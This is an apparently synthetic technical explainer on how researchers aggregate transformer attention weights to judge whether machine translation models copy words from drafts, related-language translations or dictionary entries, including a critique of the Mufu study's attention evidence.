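# Using attention weights to check whether a translation model copies from auxiliary inputs

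## Translation with extra inputs and the question of copying

Most current machine translation systems use a neural network that writes the translation piece by piece. Many also accept auxiliary inputs, which are texts other than the source sentence, such as a rough draft, the same sentence in a neighbouring language, or dictionary entries. These inputs often improve the translation, but readers can't tell how from the finished text. The model may have copied a correct word from the draft, or it may have been able to produce the word without one. Researchers have tried to find out which happened by examining the model's attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly each position in a text draws on the other positions.

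### Tokens, layers and attention

The usual network for translation is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. It represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers revises these vectors. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and then a small network processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and adds a likely one to the translation. It then runs again to produce the next token, with all the tokens it has written so far as part of its input.

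For the attention step the model derives three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one position with the keys of all the positions that this one may draw on. The better a key matches, the more of the value at that position flows into the result. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values likewise in K and V, the whole calculation is

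softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, a single number that serves as the matching score. Long vectors tend to give large scores, which slow down training, and the division by √d counteracts this. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for that query, which leaves positive numbers that sum to 1. These are the attention weights. If a position can draw on three others and the scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0, the weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The multiplication by V mixes the three values in those proportions.

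Each layer has several attention heads, which run this calculation in parallel with separately learned queries, keys and values. The smaller of the two standard models in the 2017 paper had eight heads in each of the six layers of its decoder, the part that writes the translation, so each output token had 48 sets of weights over the source sentence.

### Two architectures and one ambiguous term

That original model was an encoder-decoder, in which one stack of layers, the encoder, processes the source sentence and a second, the decoder, writes the translation. In the decoder, self-attention connects the tokens of the translation so far, and a mask blocks each position from drawing on later ones. Cross-attention takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output, so the source sentence reaches the translation only through cross-attention.

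Most large language models have only a decoder. In these models, the instruction, source sentence and translation form a single sequence, and there is no separate cross-attention (Luo, Zheng et al., 2025, *Beyond Decoder-only*). Both decoder-only and encoder-decoder models remain in use. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna et al., 2026) describes a Meta project that built one family of models of each type from Llama 3.

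In a decoder-only model, attention from a word in the output to an Indonesian word in the prompt is ordinary self-attention that links two languages. "Cross-lingual attention" is a safe name for it because the term covers both encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. The literature uses "cross-attention" loosely, so that name can mislead. *Mufu* (Lim, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that receive a draft and several translations in one prompt, calls the same weights self-attention in one place and cross-attention in another. The difference matters in practice because a cross-attention head divides its total weight of 1 among the encoder's positions only, whereas a head in a decoder-only model divides it among the instruction, the source sentence, all the auxiliary inputs and the translation so far.

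### What a model may receive, and why

A draft translation is an automatic translation into the target language that the model is asked to correct, a task known as post-editing. Other prompts contain translations of the sentence into third languages, or similar sentences with their translations. Dictionary entries and glosses give the meaning of single words, and can be listed beside the sentence or placed inside it. *GLOSS-MT* (Owusu, Moore and colleagues, 2026) replaces English noun phrases in the input with terms in Twi, a language of Ghana, so that "people" becomes *nnipa*. Some researchers add excerpts from grammar books. *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and supplies a step-by-step grammatical analysis of each sentence in two small languages, Xibe (China) and Chintang (Nepal).

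This kind of work focuses on low-resource languages, which have little text for training. Pei and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages have enough parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) to train a dedicated system. Dictionaries and grammars are much more common. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by largely the same group, cites estimates that at least 60% of languages have a dictionary or a grammar. Wordlists are also easy to update when a new institution or product gets a name.

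Extra inputs have a further use when the low-resource language is the target. Alastruey and colleagues found that many models can interpret languages they cannot write with any accuracy. A draft, or a sentence in a closely related language, gives such a model word forms it can use. Copying would also help most in this case.

To measure what the extra inputs contribute, researchers often use chrF, a score from 0 to 100 based on the character sequences that an output shares with a human reference translation. It combines precision P, the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. The usual version uses sequences of one to six characters and weights recall more heavily, with the formula 5PR/(4P + R). Lim and colleagues prefer chrF to BLEU, an older score that compares whole words, because BLEU depends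 on splitting text into words correctly, which software does badly for many low-resource languages. A word with the right stem but the wrong ending can still raise the chrF score, and so can a similar word from the wrong language.

The 2025 study translated Manchu into English with GPT-4o and got a chrF of 21.9 when the prompt held only the sentence. Adding dictionary entries for its words raised the score to 31.8. Explanations of suffixes, common word combinations and ten similar example pairs raised it to 33.7, and grammar excerpts then added almost nothing. In *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages*, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) had a linguist judge each output because they distrusted automatic scores based on their only reference, a free literary translation. Out of 272 translations into English from four Uralic languages, the linguist accepted 13 when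 the model had only the sentence and 43 when the prompt also held word analyses and glosses. For Udmurt, whose dictionary had no English translations, the count stayed at 4 of 68. So the gain came from the English words in the prompt. The model may have copied the glosses into its output, but the results fit equally well if it used them to work out what the sentence was about and then chose its own words.

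### Four origins of an output word

In an invented example, a model has to translate "The doctor closed the window of the university" into Catalan. The prompt also contains a Spanish translation that is missing its verb: *La doctora la ventana de la universidad*. The model writes *La doctora va tancar la finestra de la universitat*.

*Doctora* may be a case of verbatim copying, in which the model reproduces a string from an input unchanged. *Universitat* may come from *universidad* by form transfer, in which the model adapts the spelling, sound or script of an input word to the target language. Transliteration, such as writing "Jamaica" in Arabic letters, is form transfer between scripts. *Ventana* could have guided the choice of *finestra* through semantic alignment, in which the model matches an input word by its meaning and produces a different form. *Va tancar*, "closed", has no counterpart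 in the Spanish, so the model must have produced it from the English source and what it had learned of Catalan in training.

A model can also carry over the form of a word from the source sentence, sometimes when it should translate the meaning instead. In the Uralic study, one Komi sentence addressed to a mother began with *дона*, "dear". The model treated the capitalised word as a name and wrote "Donna".

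Pei and colleagues used a cipher to estimate how much models rely on their own knowledge when translating Manchu. They replaced each letter with another in both the Manchu sentences and the dictionary entries, so that *amban* became *encep*, and left the English unchanged. No model could have learned these words in training. Most models still translated the enciphered text nearly as well as the original, which suggests that their performance came mostly from the prompt. DeepSeek-V3's performance dropped noticeably more, perhaps because its Chinese training data contained more Manchu.

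### Why related languages make the origins hard to tell apart

A model with good Catalan would write *doctora* whether or not the prompt contained any Spanish. The match with the Spanish word could therefore come from copying or simply from the similarity of the two languages. *Universitat* is even harder to trace, because either the Spanish *universidad* or the English "university" could have supplied the form. The best clue in the sentence is the feminine ending of *doctora*. It probably came from the Spanish, since English "doctor" does not mark gender, but the model could have guessed it.

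A correct translation can overlap heavily with its source. In *TeochewBench*, Wu (2026) tested translation into Mandarin from Teochew, a Chinese variety that shares many of its written characters with Mandarin. As a control, Wu also scored the unchanged Teochew text as if it were a translation. On the 82 items whose wording was nearly the same in both varieties, the unchanged text scored 67.7 on a chrF-style metric, and for 52% of them it was identical to a reference translation apart from punctuation. Inspecting the output could not distinguish a copy from a translation for those matching items. On the 33 items most specific to Teochew, the unchanged text scored only 8.2.

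Coincidental matches are common even when the source is English and the extra input is a Twi dictionary. Owusu and colleagues counted how often the output contained the dictionary terms they had placed in passages from the Bible. Their three fine-tuned models produced 79% to 97% of these terms. But when the same models translated the English alone, they still produced 26% to 38% of them. Counting every match as copying would therefore credit the dictionary with many words the models could produce without it.

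### Which input, and used how

Which input the model used for a given word is a separate question from how it used that input, and evidence on one may not help answer the other. Suppose that when the model writes *doctora*, the attention weights fall mostly on the Spanish *doctora*, and assume for the sake of argument that those weights can be trusted. They would identify the input but would not establish verbatim copying, because the model might have taken only the meaning and gender from the Spanish word and then written a Catalan word it knew, which happens to have the same spelling. Conversely, suppose the prompt also included a Catalan draft containing the word, and the Spanish text, the draft and the output all shared an odd misspelling. This would be good evidence that the model had copied something, but would not show whether it copied from the draft or from the Spanish.

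People who correct or publish machine translations need to know whether a model copies from its auxiliary inputs, because copying can carry errors into the output. In one example from Lim and colleagues, the model's output in Acehnese, a language of Sumatra, contains the half-translated title "Insinyur-in-Chief", which also appears in the Indonesian and Sundanese translations in its prompt. Faults in a draft can survive even when a model edits heavily. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compared language models with a human post-editor on drafts written by people. The human changed about half of the segments and the models changed 87% to 99%, yet the models tended to leave overly literal drafts alone and rewrite the freer ones.

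A model that copies terms is useful to a community that maintains a dictionary, because correcting an entry also corrects later translations without new training. But the model will also copy bad entries into its translations. In the Twi experiment, only 36% of the inserted terms appeared in the human translation of the passages. Many of the others may reflect legitimate variation between two free translations, but the dictionary was largely machine-made, and models that write up to 97% of its terms will repeat its mistakes.

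Developers have to decide which auxiliary inputs are worth the computation. If the model only copies strings from the draft, translations into five other languages add computation but no benefit. If it matches meanings across the translations, a language in a different script may be worth including, though a developer who selected inputs by similarity of spelling would leave it out.

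## How attention weights become a share for each input

A single translation produces too many attention weights to inspect individually. For example, if a decoder-only model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer receives a 200-token prompt and writes a 20-token translation, each of its 1,024 heads assigns a weight to every prompt token for each output token, which makes about four million weights. To find out whether the model drew more on the draft or on an Indonesian translation, researchers have to reduce these weights to one number for each input. They use different methods to do this, and the choice of method can change which input appears to matter most.

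### From stored weights to a share

The researcher first runs the model and stores its attention weights. In *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) store the weights for each translation in a table with four dimensions: layer, head, output token and input token. For M2M-100, an encoder-decoder model, they use the cross-attention weights. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has only a decoder, so they extract the weights between output and input tokens from a larger self-attention table. They prompt the model to put the translation between two markers, which makes it easy to locate.

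Next, the researcher marks which tokens belong to which input. *G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of idioms with and without an English gloss, records the characters at which the idiom and the gloss begin and end. The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, then converts these into token positions, giving stretches of tokens called spans. The instruction, the language labels and the text already generated also need spans for the shares to add up to 1.

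The last step is to aggregate. Let Aₗₕ(t, k) be the weight that output position t gives to token k at layer l and head h, in a model with L layers of H heads. The attention share of a span s at position t is

a(s, t) = (1/LH) Σₗ Σₕ Σₖ Aₗₕ(t, k)

where k runs over the tokens of s. Leng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAVE*, use this formula to compare how much attention a model gives to an image and to the text around it. Averaging a(s, t) over all output positions gives a(s), the span's share for the whole translation. The length-normalised version is

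a(s)/n

where n is the number of tokens in the span. It gives the average weight per token, and these averages don't sum to 1 across spans. Lim and colleagues average over heads, add up the layers and normalise by length. Adding layers instead of averaging them multiplies every result by the same number, so it leaves the ranking unchanged.

Researchers usually show the result in one of two ways. A heatmap for one output word shades each input token by its weight, so a reader can see whether the attention falls on a matching word or on a comma. A bar chart has one bar per span, usually averaged over many sentences. Averaging makes it harder to accuse the researchers of picking a flattering example, but the chart hides which words received the attention. Neither display separates the heads. To do that, *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a study of models that write out their reasoning before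 they answer, adds a grid for each part of the text, with one cell for each head in each layer.

### An example with two heads

Suppose a model has two heads, and its prompt has four spans: an English source, an Indonesian translation, a draft and an attention sink. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention but adds little content. The weights for one output word are as follows.

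| Span | Tokens | Head A | Head B | Average | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English source | 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| Indonesian translation | 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.0375 |
| Draft | 20 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Sink | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The draft has a larger total share than the Indonesian translation (0.40 versus 0.375), but the Indonesian translation has a larger share per token (0.0375 versus 0.020). The sink's share per token is far larger than either. Neither head divides its attention almost evenly between the two texts, although the averages suggest that the model does. Only head A points to the Indonesian translation, while head B gives it less attention than any other span.

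Some researchers drop the attention sink and rescale the remaining weights, as *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) does with the token that marks the beginning of the sequence. Doing so in this example would still leave the draft with the largest total share.

### Which layers and heads to include

Averaging over all layers and heads is a reasonable default when nobody knows which heads matter. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) compared attention with saliency maps, which they made by blanking out parts of a recording and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In a speech recogniser with six decoder layers of eight heads, the correlation between attention and these maps ranged from −0.02 to 0.52 for single heads. Averaging the heads within a layer gave 0.11 in the first layer and 0.59 in the last. Averaging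 over all layers and heads gave 0.58, close to the best result.

An average can also hide a head with one specific function. If one head among 1,024 puts 0.70 of its attention on the Indonesian translation, it adds less than 0.001 to that span's overall share. A researcher interested in copying might therefore prefer to look at a few heads instead.

Choosing heads by their attention to a span can make the measurement circular. Ye and colleagues rank heads by how much attention they give to the span under study, keep the top ten for each example, and then keep the 50 heads that appear most often in these lists. This is a sensible way to find heads that attend to a gloss, but it can't show that the gloss receives much attention overall, because the heads were selected for attending to it. In the two-head example, choosing the best head for the Indonesian translation gives the translation 0.70,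 and choosing the best head for the draft gives the draft 0.65. *RCStat* (2025), which uses a related score instead of plain weights, selects heads by their scores over the whole sequence and then compares all spans on the same heads.

Researchers also disagree about which layers to use. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, leave out the first and last layers when they compare heads, arguing that the first mostly reflects the input embeddings and the last is specialised for output. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) uses only the last four layers, including the final one that Zhang and colleagues leave out. Without independent evidence of what particular layers and heads do, a ranking of inputs is more convincing if it holds across several choices of layers and heads.

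### Length, script and the size of a token

Summing the attention weights over a span favours long spans, because they have more tokens that receive attention, while dividing the sum by the span's length favours short ones, because a single strongly attended token can lift a short span above a long one. Systems that rank documents by the attention they receive from a search query may add up the weights over each document's tokens, as in the formula in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026). Zhang and colleagues, who also work with documents, divide by the number of tokens.

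A translation's length in tokens depends partly on its script. A tokeniser trained mostly on English may keep a common Indonesian word whole but split a Bengali or Burmese word into many pieces. Suppose that in the two-head example the draft and the Indonesian translation each have ten words, but the draft takes 20 tokens because the tokeniser splits each of its words in two. The Indonesian translation's lead per token then comes from this splitting, and the draft leads again per word, with 0.040 against 0.0375.

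*Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) handles a similar problem by dividing text into the shortest segments whose boundaries do not split a token from any of the tokenisers being compared, then adding up the attention within each segment. Words could serve as the segments in a translation prompt, at least in scripts that separate them. There is also a good argument for the plain sum here. If every span is a translation of the same sentence, each has roughly the same content, however many tokens it takes.

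Zhao and colleagues avoid differences in output tokenisation by averaging over the tokens of each translation, which leaves one distribution over the same English source tokens for every target language. This method can't make a Bengali and an Indonesian input comparable, because those inputs don't share tokens. It also counts an output word split into five tokens five times as much as a word that is a single token.

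### Maximum or average

Taking the maximum instead of the average would reverse the ranking in the two-head example. The draft has the higher average share, but the Indonesian translation has the higher maximum, at 0.70 compared with 0.65. A maximum preserves a strong signal from one head or one token, but a single stray weight can also decide the result. Taking the maximum doesn't remove the effect of length either, because spans with more tokens have more chances of a high weight.

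Papi and colleagues tested both the maximum and the average when they shrank their saliency maps to match the attention weights. To score each map, they deleted the parts of the recording it ranked highest and measured how much worse the transcript became. Maps reduced by maximum scored 57.0 and maps reduced by average scored 53.0, where higher is better. Averaging had blurred narrow peaks in the sound frequencies. Text has no frequency axis, so this is only weak evidence that averaging may also blur a peak on one input word.

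The same choice arises when researchers match an output word to its most attended word and ignore the rest. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, compared attention in two German–English systems with human word alignments. The same system did better whether they scored only the most attended word or the whole distribution. But people linked both nouns and verbs to just over one source word on average, while the model's attention was much more spread out for verbs, so keeping only the top word discards more of the attention for a verb than for a noun.

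### The text already generated

A decoder-only model divides its attention between the inputs and the translation generated so far. Leng and colleagues tracked these shares while two vision-language models worked through a mathematical problem. The image's share fell steadily as the answer grew, and the answer's share rose. *From Reasoning to Answer* also reports that answer tokens attended more to the answer than to the reasoning before it. Lim and colleagues leave the generated text out of their bar chart, although it receives a significant portion of the attention.

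Leaving out the generated text's share doesn't change how the inputs rank at a single position. But if the researcher rescales the remaining shares to sum to 1 before averaging over positions, the order of the averages can change. For example, suppose a prompt contains only a draft and an Indonesian translation. Early in the output, the draft receives 0.50, the Indonesian translation 0.40 and the generated text 0.10. Later the figures are 0.06, 0.14 and 0.80. The draft has the higher average without rescaling, 0.28 to 0.27, but rescaling puts the Indonesian translation ahead, 0.57 to 0.43, because it gives the small amount of attention the inputs receive late in the output as much weight as the large amount they receive early on.

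### The position that predicts a word

A model predicts each token at the position before it. In the Catalan sentence from the earlier example, it predicts *finestra* ("window") at the position of the preceding word, *la*, so the weights that could have influenced this prediction are in the row for *la*. The row for *finestra* holds the weights from the next step, when the model predicts the word after it. For the first word of a translation, the right row is the one for the last token of the prompt, which may be just a colon.

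The row is easy to get wrong by one position, because software usually labels each row by the token the model has just taken in, not the one it produces next. Papers can also be unclear about which row they use. Zhang and colleagues analyse the attention "of the first generated answer token", which could mean the row that produces that token or the row that takes it in. Lim and colleagues are more explicit that they use the weights right before the model produces the word.

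*Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (2020) recommends the later row for matching words in a finished translation with words in its source. When the model computes this row, it already has the target word as an input, so the lower layers represent that word better and the attention can adapt to the word that actually appeared. That helps to find the source word with the same meaning. The later row is the wrong one for checking whether the model copied a word, because the model computes it after choosing the word, so it can't explain the choice.

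A tokeniser may split a word into several tokens, such as *universitat* into *univers* and *itat*. The row before *univers* holds the attention weights for choosing the word, and the next row holds those for completing it. Once the model has produced *univers*, the rest of the word may depend little on the inputs. Averaging the two rows can therefore make an input look less important than it was when the model chose the word.

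### Free generation or a forced translation

The researcher can let the model generate its own translation or force it to process a given one, usually the human reference. With free generation, the weights belong to words the model actually produced, as a test for copying requires. Ye and colleagues use free generation and select the most probable token at each step. The researcher doesn't need to store the weights during generation, because feeding the finished translation back through the model in one pass gives the same weights, apart from small rounding differences.

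Freely generated translations are hard to compare because two models, or one model with two prompts, may write different words, and a difference in attention may only reflect that. Poor translations are another problem. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the outputs and kept the best 2,000 sentences per language from M2M-100 and the best 500 from Llama-3, so their averages describe attention in the more successful translations.

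Forcing the reference gives every model and prompt the same words. Ghader and Monz did this when measuring how well their systems predicted each word, supplying the reference up to that point as the preceding text. But the model might have written something else. Suppose the reference has *tancà*, another Catalan form for "closed", where the model would have written *va tancar*. The model computes the row before the verb when neither form has been supplied, so the weights are the same in both cases. Using them to explain *tancà* would attribute to the model a choice it did not make. One precaution is to count only the positions where the reference token is also the model's first choice.

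### What an irrelevant input would receive

A share of 0.375 means little unless we know what share the span would have received anyway. In one model that Leng and colleagues examined, the standard opening line "You are a helpful assistant" kept a noticeable share of attention during a math problem, though it contributed nothing to solving it.

The simplest baseline is each input's share of the tokens. If attention were spread evenly over the 41 tokens in the two-head example, the Indonesian translation would receive 0.24 of it and the draft 0.49. The Indonesian translation actually receives about 1.5 times its expected share and the draft only 0.8 times, although the draft receives more attention in total. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* uses a variant of this comparison to study constraints in instructions. For each head, it finds the smallest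 set of tokens that holds half the attention, then divides the constraint's share of that set by its share of the whole text. A result above 1 means the constraint is over-represented among the tokens that receive the most attention.

Counting tokens does not correct for position. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) points out that, because of the mask, early tokens have more opportunities to receive attention than late ones. This matters less for the inputs than for the generated text, since all the inputs come before the translation and every output token can attend to them. But a model may still favour certain positions in the prompt. If the most closely related language always comes last, its share could reflect either the language or its position, and the researcher would have to shuffle the order to tell which.

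A better baseline removes the reason to attend to the span and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024) does this for document search. It measures the attention that each document receives from the real query, replaces the query with "N/A", measures again and subtracts the second measurement from the first. The second run showed strong attention to punctuation and other tokens that have no bearing on relevance.

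In translation, the equivalent would be to replace the Indonesian translation with an unrelated Indonesian sentence that has the same number of tokens. The source, the draft and the order would stay the same, and the researcher would force the original output so that both runs contain the same words. If the span's share fell from 0.375 to 0.30, most of that share would have had little to do with what the sentence said. A fall to 0.05 would mean that attention depended heavily on the content. A single unrelated sentence might attract attention for some other reason, such as an unusual name, so averaging over several replacements would be safer.

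Researchers can also compare two versions of a prompt. Zhang and colleagues gave models 18 documents, with and without an instruction naming the two that held the answer. For each layer, they rescaled the documents' shares to sum to 1 and subtracted one run's shares from the other's. Attention moved towards the named documents, mostly in the deeper layers. Because of the rescaling, the result shows how attention shifted among the documents, but not whether the documents as a group gained or lost attention to the rest of the prompt. The choice of examples also favoured a clear effect, because the researchers began with questions that the model answered correctly only with the instruction and left out those where the instruction turned a right answer into a wrong one.

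## Attention over translations in several languages

Researchers plotted attention over several translations of one sentence before the transformer appeared. They used recurrent networks, which process a sentence token by token and carry a state forward. These networks computed attention only once per output token for each encoder, so there were no layers or heads to average.

### Two source languages, then five

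A second translation can resolve an ambiguity in the first. The English word "bank" has several meanings, but a German version of the sentence that contains *Flussufer*, "river bank", leaves only one. *Multi-Source Neural Translation* (Zoph and Knight, 2016) applied this idea in a system that translated into English from French and German versions of the same sentence. Each source language had its own encoder and attention. For each English word, the decoder predicted a position in the French sentence and another in the German one, weighted the words within ten places of each position, and formed one weighted sum per language. A learned matrix then combined the two sums with the decoder's state.

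The attention weights in this design can't show which language mattered more. The softmax runs separately over the French and the German, so the weights for each language sum to 1. A French word can have a weight close to 1 even if the matrix reduces the French input to almost nothing. The weights can only link an English word to its likely counterparts within each language.

The translation scores provided the evidence that the second language helped. BLEU rose from 25.2 with French alone to 30.0 with French and German. When Zoph and Knight gave a version without attention the same French sentence twice, it scored 20.7, compared with 21.0 for a single copy, so a second encoder did not help without a second language. English and French together improved translation into German by only about one point. Zoph and Knight took the difference in gains as evidence that source languages help each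 other more when they differ more, but two combinations with different target languages are weak evidence for a general rule.

Dabre, Cromieres and Kurohashi (2017), in *Enabling Multi-Source Neural Machine Translation By Concatenating Source Sentences In Multiple Languages*, used a simpler design. They joined the Bengali, English, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu versions of a sentence into one input, with no separators, and trained an ordinary system to translate it into Hindi. Because the model has a single encoder and a single softmax, the five languages do compete for attention, as the inputs in a language model's prompt do.

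In plots of the weights for a few test sentences, most of the attention went to Bengali, Marathi and Telugu, and hardly any went to English and Tamil. The first three languages also have the words that most resemble Hindi words, with lexical similarity scores of 0.52 for Bengali, 0.51 for Marathi and 0.42 for Telugu, compared with 0.30 for Tamil and 0.20 for English. The languages always appeared in the same order, but the three that received the most attention came first, third and fifth, so a simple preference for the start or end of the input can't explain the pattern.

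However, ease of translation could account for this. When Dabre and colleagues trained a separate system for each source language, BLEU was 24.6 from Marathi, 19.1 from Bengali, 16.6 from Telugu, 11.1 from English and 10.4 from Tamil. The three languages most similar to Hindi therefore also gave the three highest scores. In another of their systems, which translated French and Spanish into English, attention favoured Spanish. They explained this preference by translation quality, because Spanish alone scored about nine points higher than French alone.

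They concluded that the five-language system had learned to practically ignore English and Tamil, but their scores for pairs of languages give some reason to doubt this. Adding Bengali to Marathi raised BLEU by 4.4 points and adding Telugu raised it by 3.0, but adding English or Tamil still raised it by about one point. When added to Bengali, English raised BLEU by 1.6 points and Tamil by 0.7, although English is less similar to Hindi than Tamil is. Training a system on only the other three languages would have shown whether English and Tamil contributed anything to the five-language result, but they did not do this.

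### The Mufu prompt and its training

In their method, Mufu, Lim and colleagues moved the same idea into the prompt of a language model and added a draft translation. They begin the prompt by naming the languages, warning that the translations may contain errors and asking for a corrected translation. They then give the English sentence, five automatic translations into other languages and an automatic draft in the target language, each with a label. They end with a label such as "Corrected Achinese" (their spelling of Acehnese) to mark where the model should begin. Other versions of the prompt have ten or twenty auxiliary translations.

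For most target languages, the auxiliary languages are the nearest ones by geography and family descent in the URIEL database. They are ordered from most distant to closest, so the closest language always comes last, just before the draft.

A larger "teacher" model, Google's PaLM 2 S, wrote all the auxiliary translations and drafts, given five examples. Lim and colleagues then trained "student" models to produce the human translation from the finished prompt. The students included smaller PaLM 2 models and the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's family of open models. The training set had only 787 English sentences, each with translations into 201 target languages, and every student trained on all the languages together. For comparison, Lim and colleagues also trained each student on the English sentence alone (the baseline) and on the English sentence with only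 the draft.

A student that copied its draft word for word would score exactly as well as the teacher, but the students scored lower in some cases and higher in others. On news sentences, the teacher's Russian drafts scored 56.2 chrF, while Gemma 7B's translations, made from these drafts with the help of twenty auxiliary translations, scored 40.2. Lim and colleagues attribute such losses partly to the small amount of training data for each language. In Shan, a language of Myanmar, the teacher's drafts scored 2.9 on the main test set and Gemma 7B's translations scored 34.3, so most of the correct Shan words must have come from somewhere other than the draft. Copying the draft verbatim is therefore at most part of what these models do.

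### Three words and what the model attended to

Lim and colleagues present the attention weights as a "mechanistic explanation of the improvement in translation performance". Such an explanation would identify the steps inside the model that produce the better output. Their evidence consists of three words translated by Gemma 2B and bar charts for five target languages. Their revised version, posted in November 2025, has the same abstract, and its public record lists no change to this analysis.

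The first word comes from a sentence about the capture of "the Italian Tenth Army's Engineer-in-Chief". The Acehnese draft left most of this phrase in English. The student wrote *Insinyur-in-Chief Angkatan Darek Italia Keupulôh*, using *Keupulôh* for "tenth" where the human reference has *kesiploh*. Just before producing *Keupulôh*, the model attended to *Sepuluh* in the Javanese translation, *Kesepuluh* in the Indonesian and *ka-10* in the Minangkabau. These are the only auxiliary translations that contain the number, since the Malay and Sundanese ones omit it. Lim and colleagues averaged the weights over "multiple heads and layers", which they do not list.

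They conclude that the model transferred the form of the word from these inputs. This is plausible, and the wording, which readers can compare without attention weights, supports it at least as well as the attention does. The student's phrase follows the Indonesian translation, *Insinyur-in-Chief Angkatan Darat Italia Kesepuluh*, word for word and changes the spelling of two words. Its ending *-pulôh* is also closer to the Indonesian *-puluh* than to the *-ploh* of the reference.

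*Ka-10* can't have supplied that ending, because it has a numeral where the other words have letters. If the model used *Ka-10*, it took either the prefix or the meaning. The attention weights therefore look alike for inputs that could have provided the form and for one that could have provided little more than the meaning.

*Keupulôh* may have come from another source. "Tenth" appears in both the English sentence and the draft, so the model did not need the Indonesian to get the meaning. It may also have learned an Acehnese word for "tenth" in training. The baseline model, which trained on the same sentences, left the number out, which suggests that the word was hard to produce unaided. But the baseline translated the whole sentence poorly, so this omission is weak evidence. Lim and colleagues did not remove *Kesepuluh* from the prompt or replace it with another ordinal to see whether the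 output changed.

The second example uses the same language, written in Arabic script. The sentence describes a Mancunian, a Bostonian, a Jamaican and a Sydneysider having dinner in Toronto. This time the draft was useless because it only repeated a single word. The student still wrote the name of Jamaica correctly in Arabic script while attending to the name in the prompt. It can't have copied the name verbatim, because no input contained it in Arabic script. The model either transliterated the name or had already learned its Arabic spelling.

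It is harder to tell which input the student transliterated. The Javanese, Sundanese, Indonesian and Minangkabau translations have *Jamaika*, while the English and the Malay have "Jamaican". The student's word has no final *n*, which fits *Jamaika*, but the student could also have left off the *n* because it knew the country's name. "Bostonian", in the same sentence, appears in the English and in all five auxiliary translations, so the student had at least as much to work from. Yet it produced a garbled word that Lim and colleagues romanise as *bsktwsy*, where the reference has *bwstwny*. They do not discuss the attention for that word. If it fell on "Bostonian" just as clearly, attention to a name would not be enough to explain a correct transliteration.

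The third example is meant to show semantic alignment. The target language is Mizo, spoken in north-east India, and the English sentence contains "minimum". The student produced *berah*, "the most", which also occurs in the reference. While producing it, the student attended in part to the Bengali and Burmese words for "at least". Neither resembles *berah* in script or sound, so if these words helped, it must have been through their meaning.

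This is the weakest of the three examples because the rest of the translation is so bad. The reference uses *pheikhawk*, "shoe", three times, but the word never appears in the student's output, which does contain *gyhoeddwyd*, Welsh for "published". The reference has *A lo berah* where the output has *Thil buaithlak berah*, so only the superlative matches, and a common word like "most" could appear in the right place by chance. As with "Tenth", the English source also supplied the meaning.

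Lim and colleagues do not explain how they chose these examples. They also do not report how often attention falls on a matching word across the validation sentences, or how often it does so when the model then writes the wrong word. Without these counts, the examples show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is or whether it is associated with correct translation.

### Attention shares for five target languages

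The bar charts cover more text and show, for each of five targets, the attention from the generated translation to each part of the prompt, divided by length and combined over the validation examples. Among the auxiliary translations, Indonesian received the most attention for Acehnese in both scripts, Burmese for Mizo, Rundi for Kinyarwanda, and Zulu for Swati. Indonesian and Zulu also received more than the English source. Lim and colleagues describe the favoured inputs as "useful" or "helpful", which assumes that a model benefits from what it attends to.

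The favoured languages share several traits besides any benefit they bring. The table gives their positions in the prompt and the teacher's average chrF when translating into them, along with the highest score among the other four auxiliary languages.

| Target language | Favoured auxiliary language | Place among the five | Teacher's chrF | Highest chrF among the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
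| Acehnese, Latin script | Indonesian | 4th | 72.3 | 70.2 (Malay) |
| Acehnese, Arabic script | Indonesian | 4th | 72.3 | 70.2 (Malay) |
| Mizo | Burmese | 4th | 51.7 | 52.5 (Bengali) |
| Kinyarwanda | Rundi | 5th | 21.4 | 49.2 (Chichewa) |
| Swati | Zulu | 5th | 55.9 | 54.5 (Sesotho) |

The languages that received the most attention are all in the last two places, near the draft and the output. Position can't fully explain this, since Minangkabau comes last in the Acehnese prompts but received less attention than Indonesian. Translation accuracy fits most rows about as well as position does. In the Indonesian and Zulu cases, the translation that received the most attention was also the most accurate, and the Burmese and Bengali translations were nearly equal in accuracy.

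Kinyarwanda is the exception. The teacher translated much better into Chichewa than into Rundi, but the model attended more to Rundi, the closest relative of Kinyarwanda among the five. This suggests that relatedness matters apart from translation quality, unless the model attended more to Rundi only because it always came last in the list. The division by length also complicates the ranking, because it penalises scripts that are split into many tokens.

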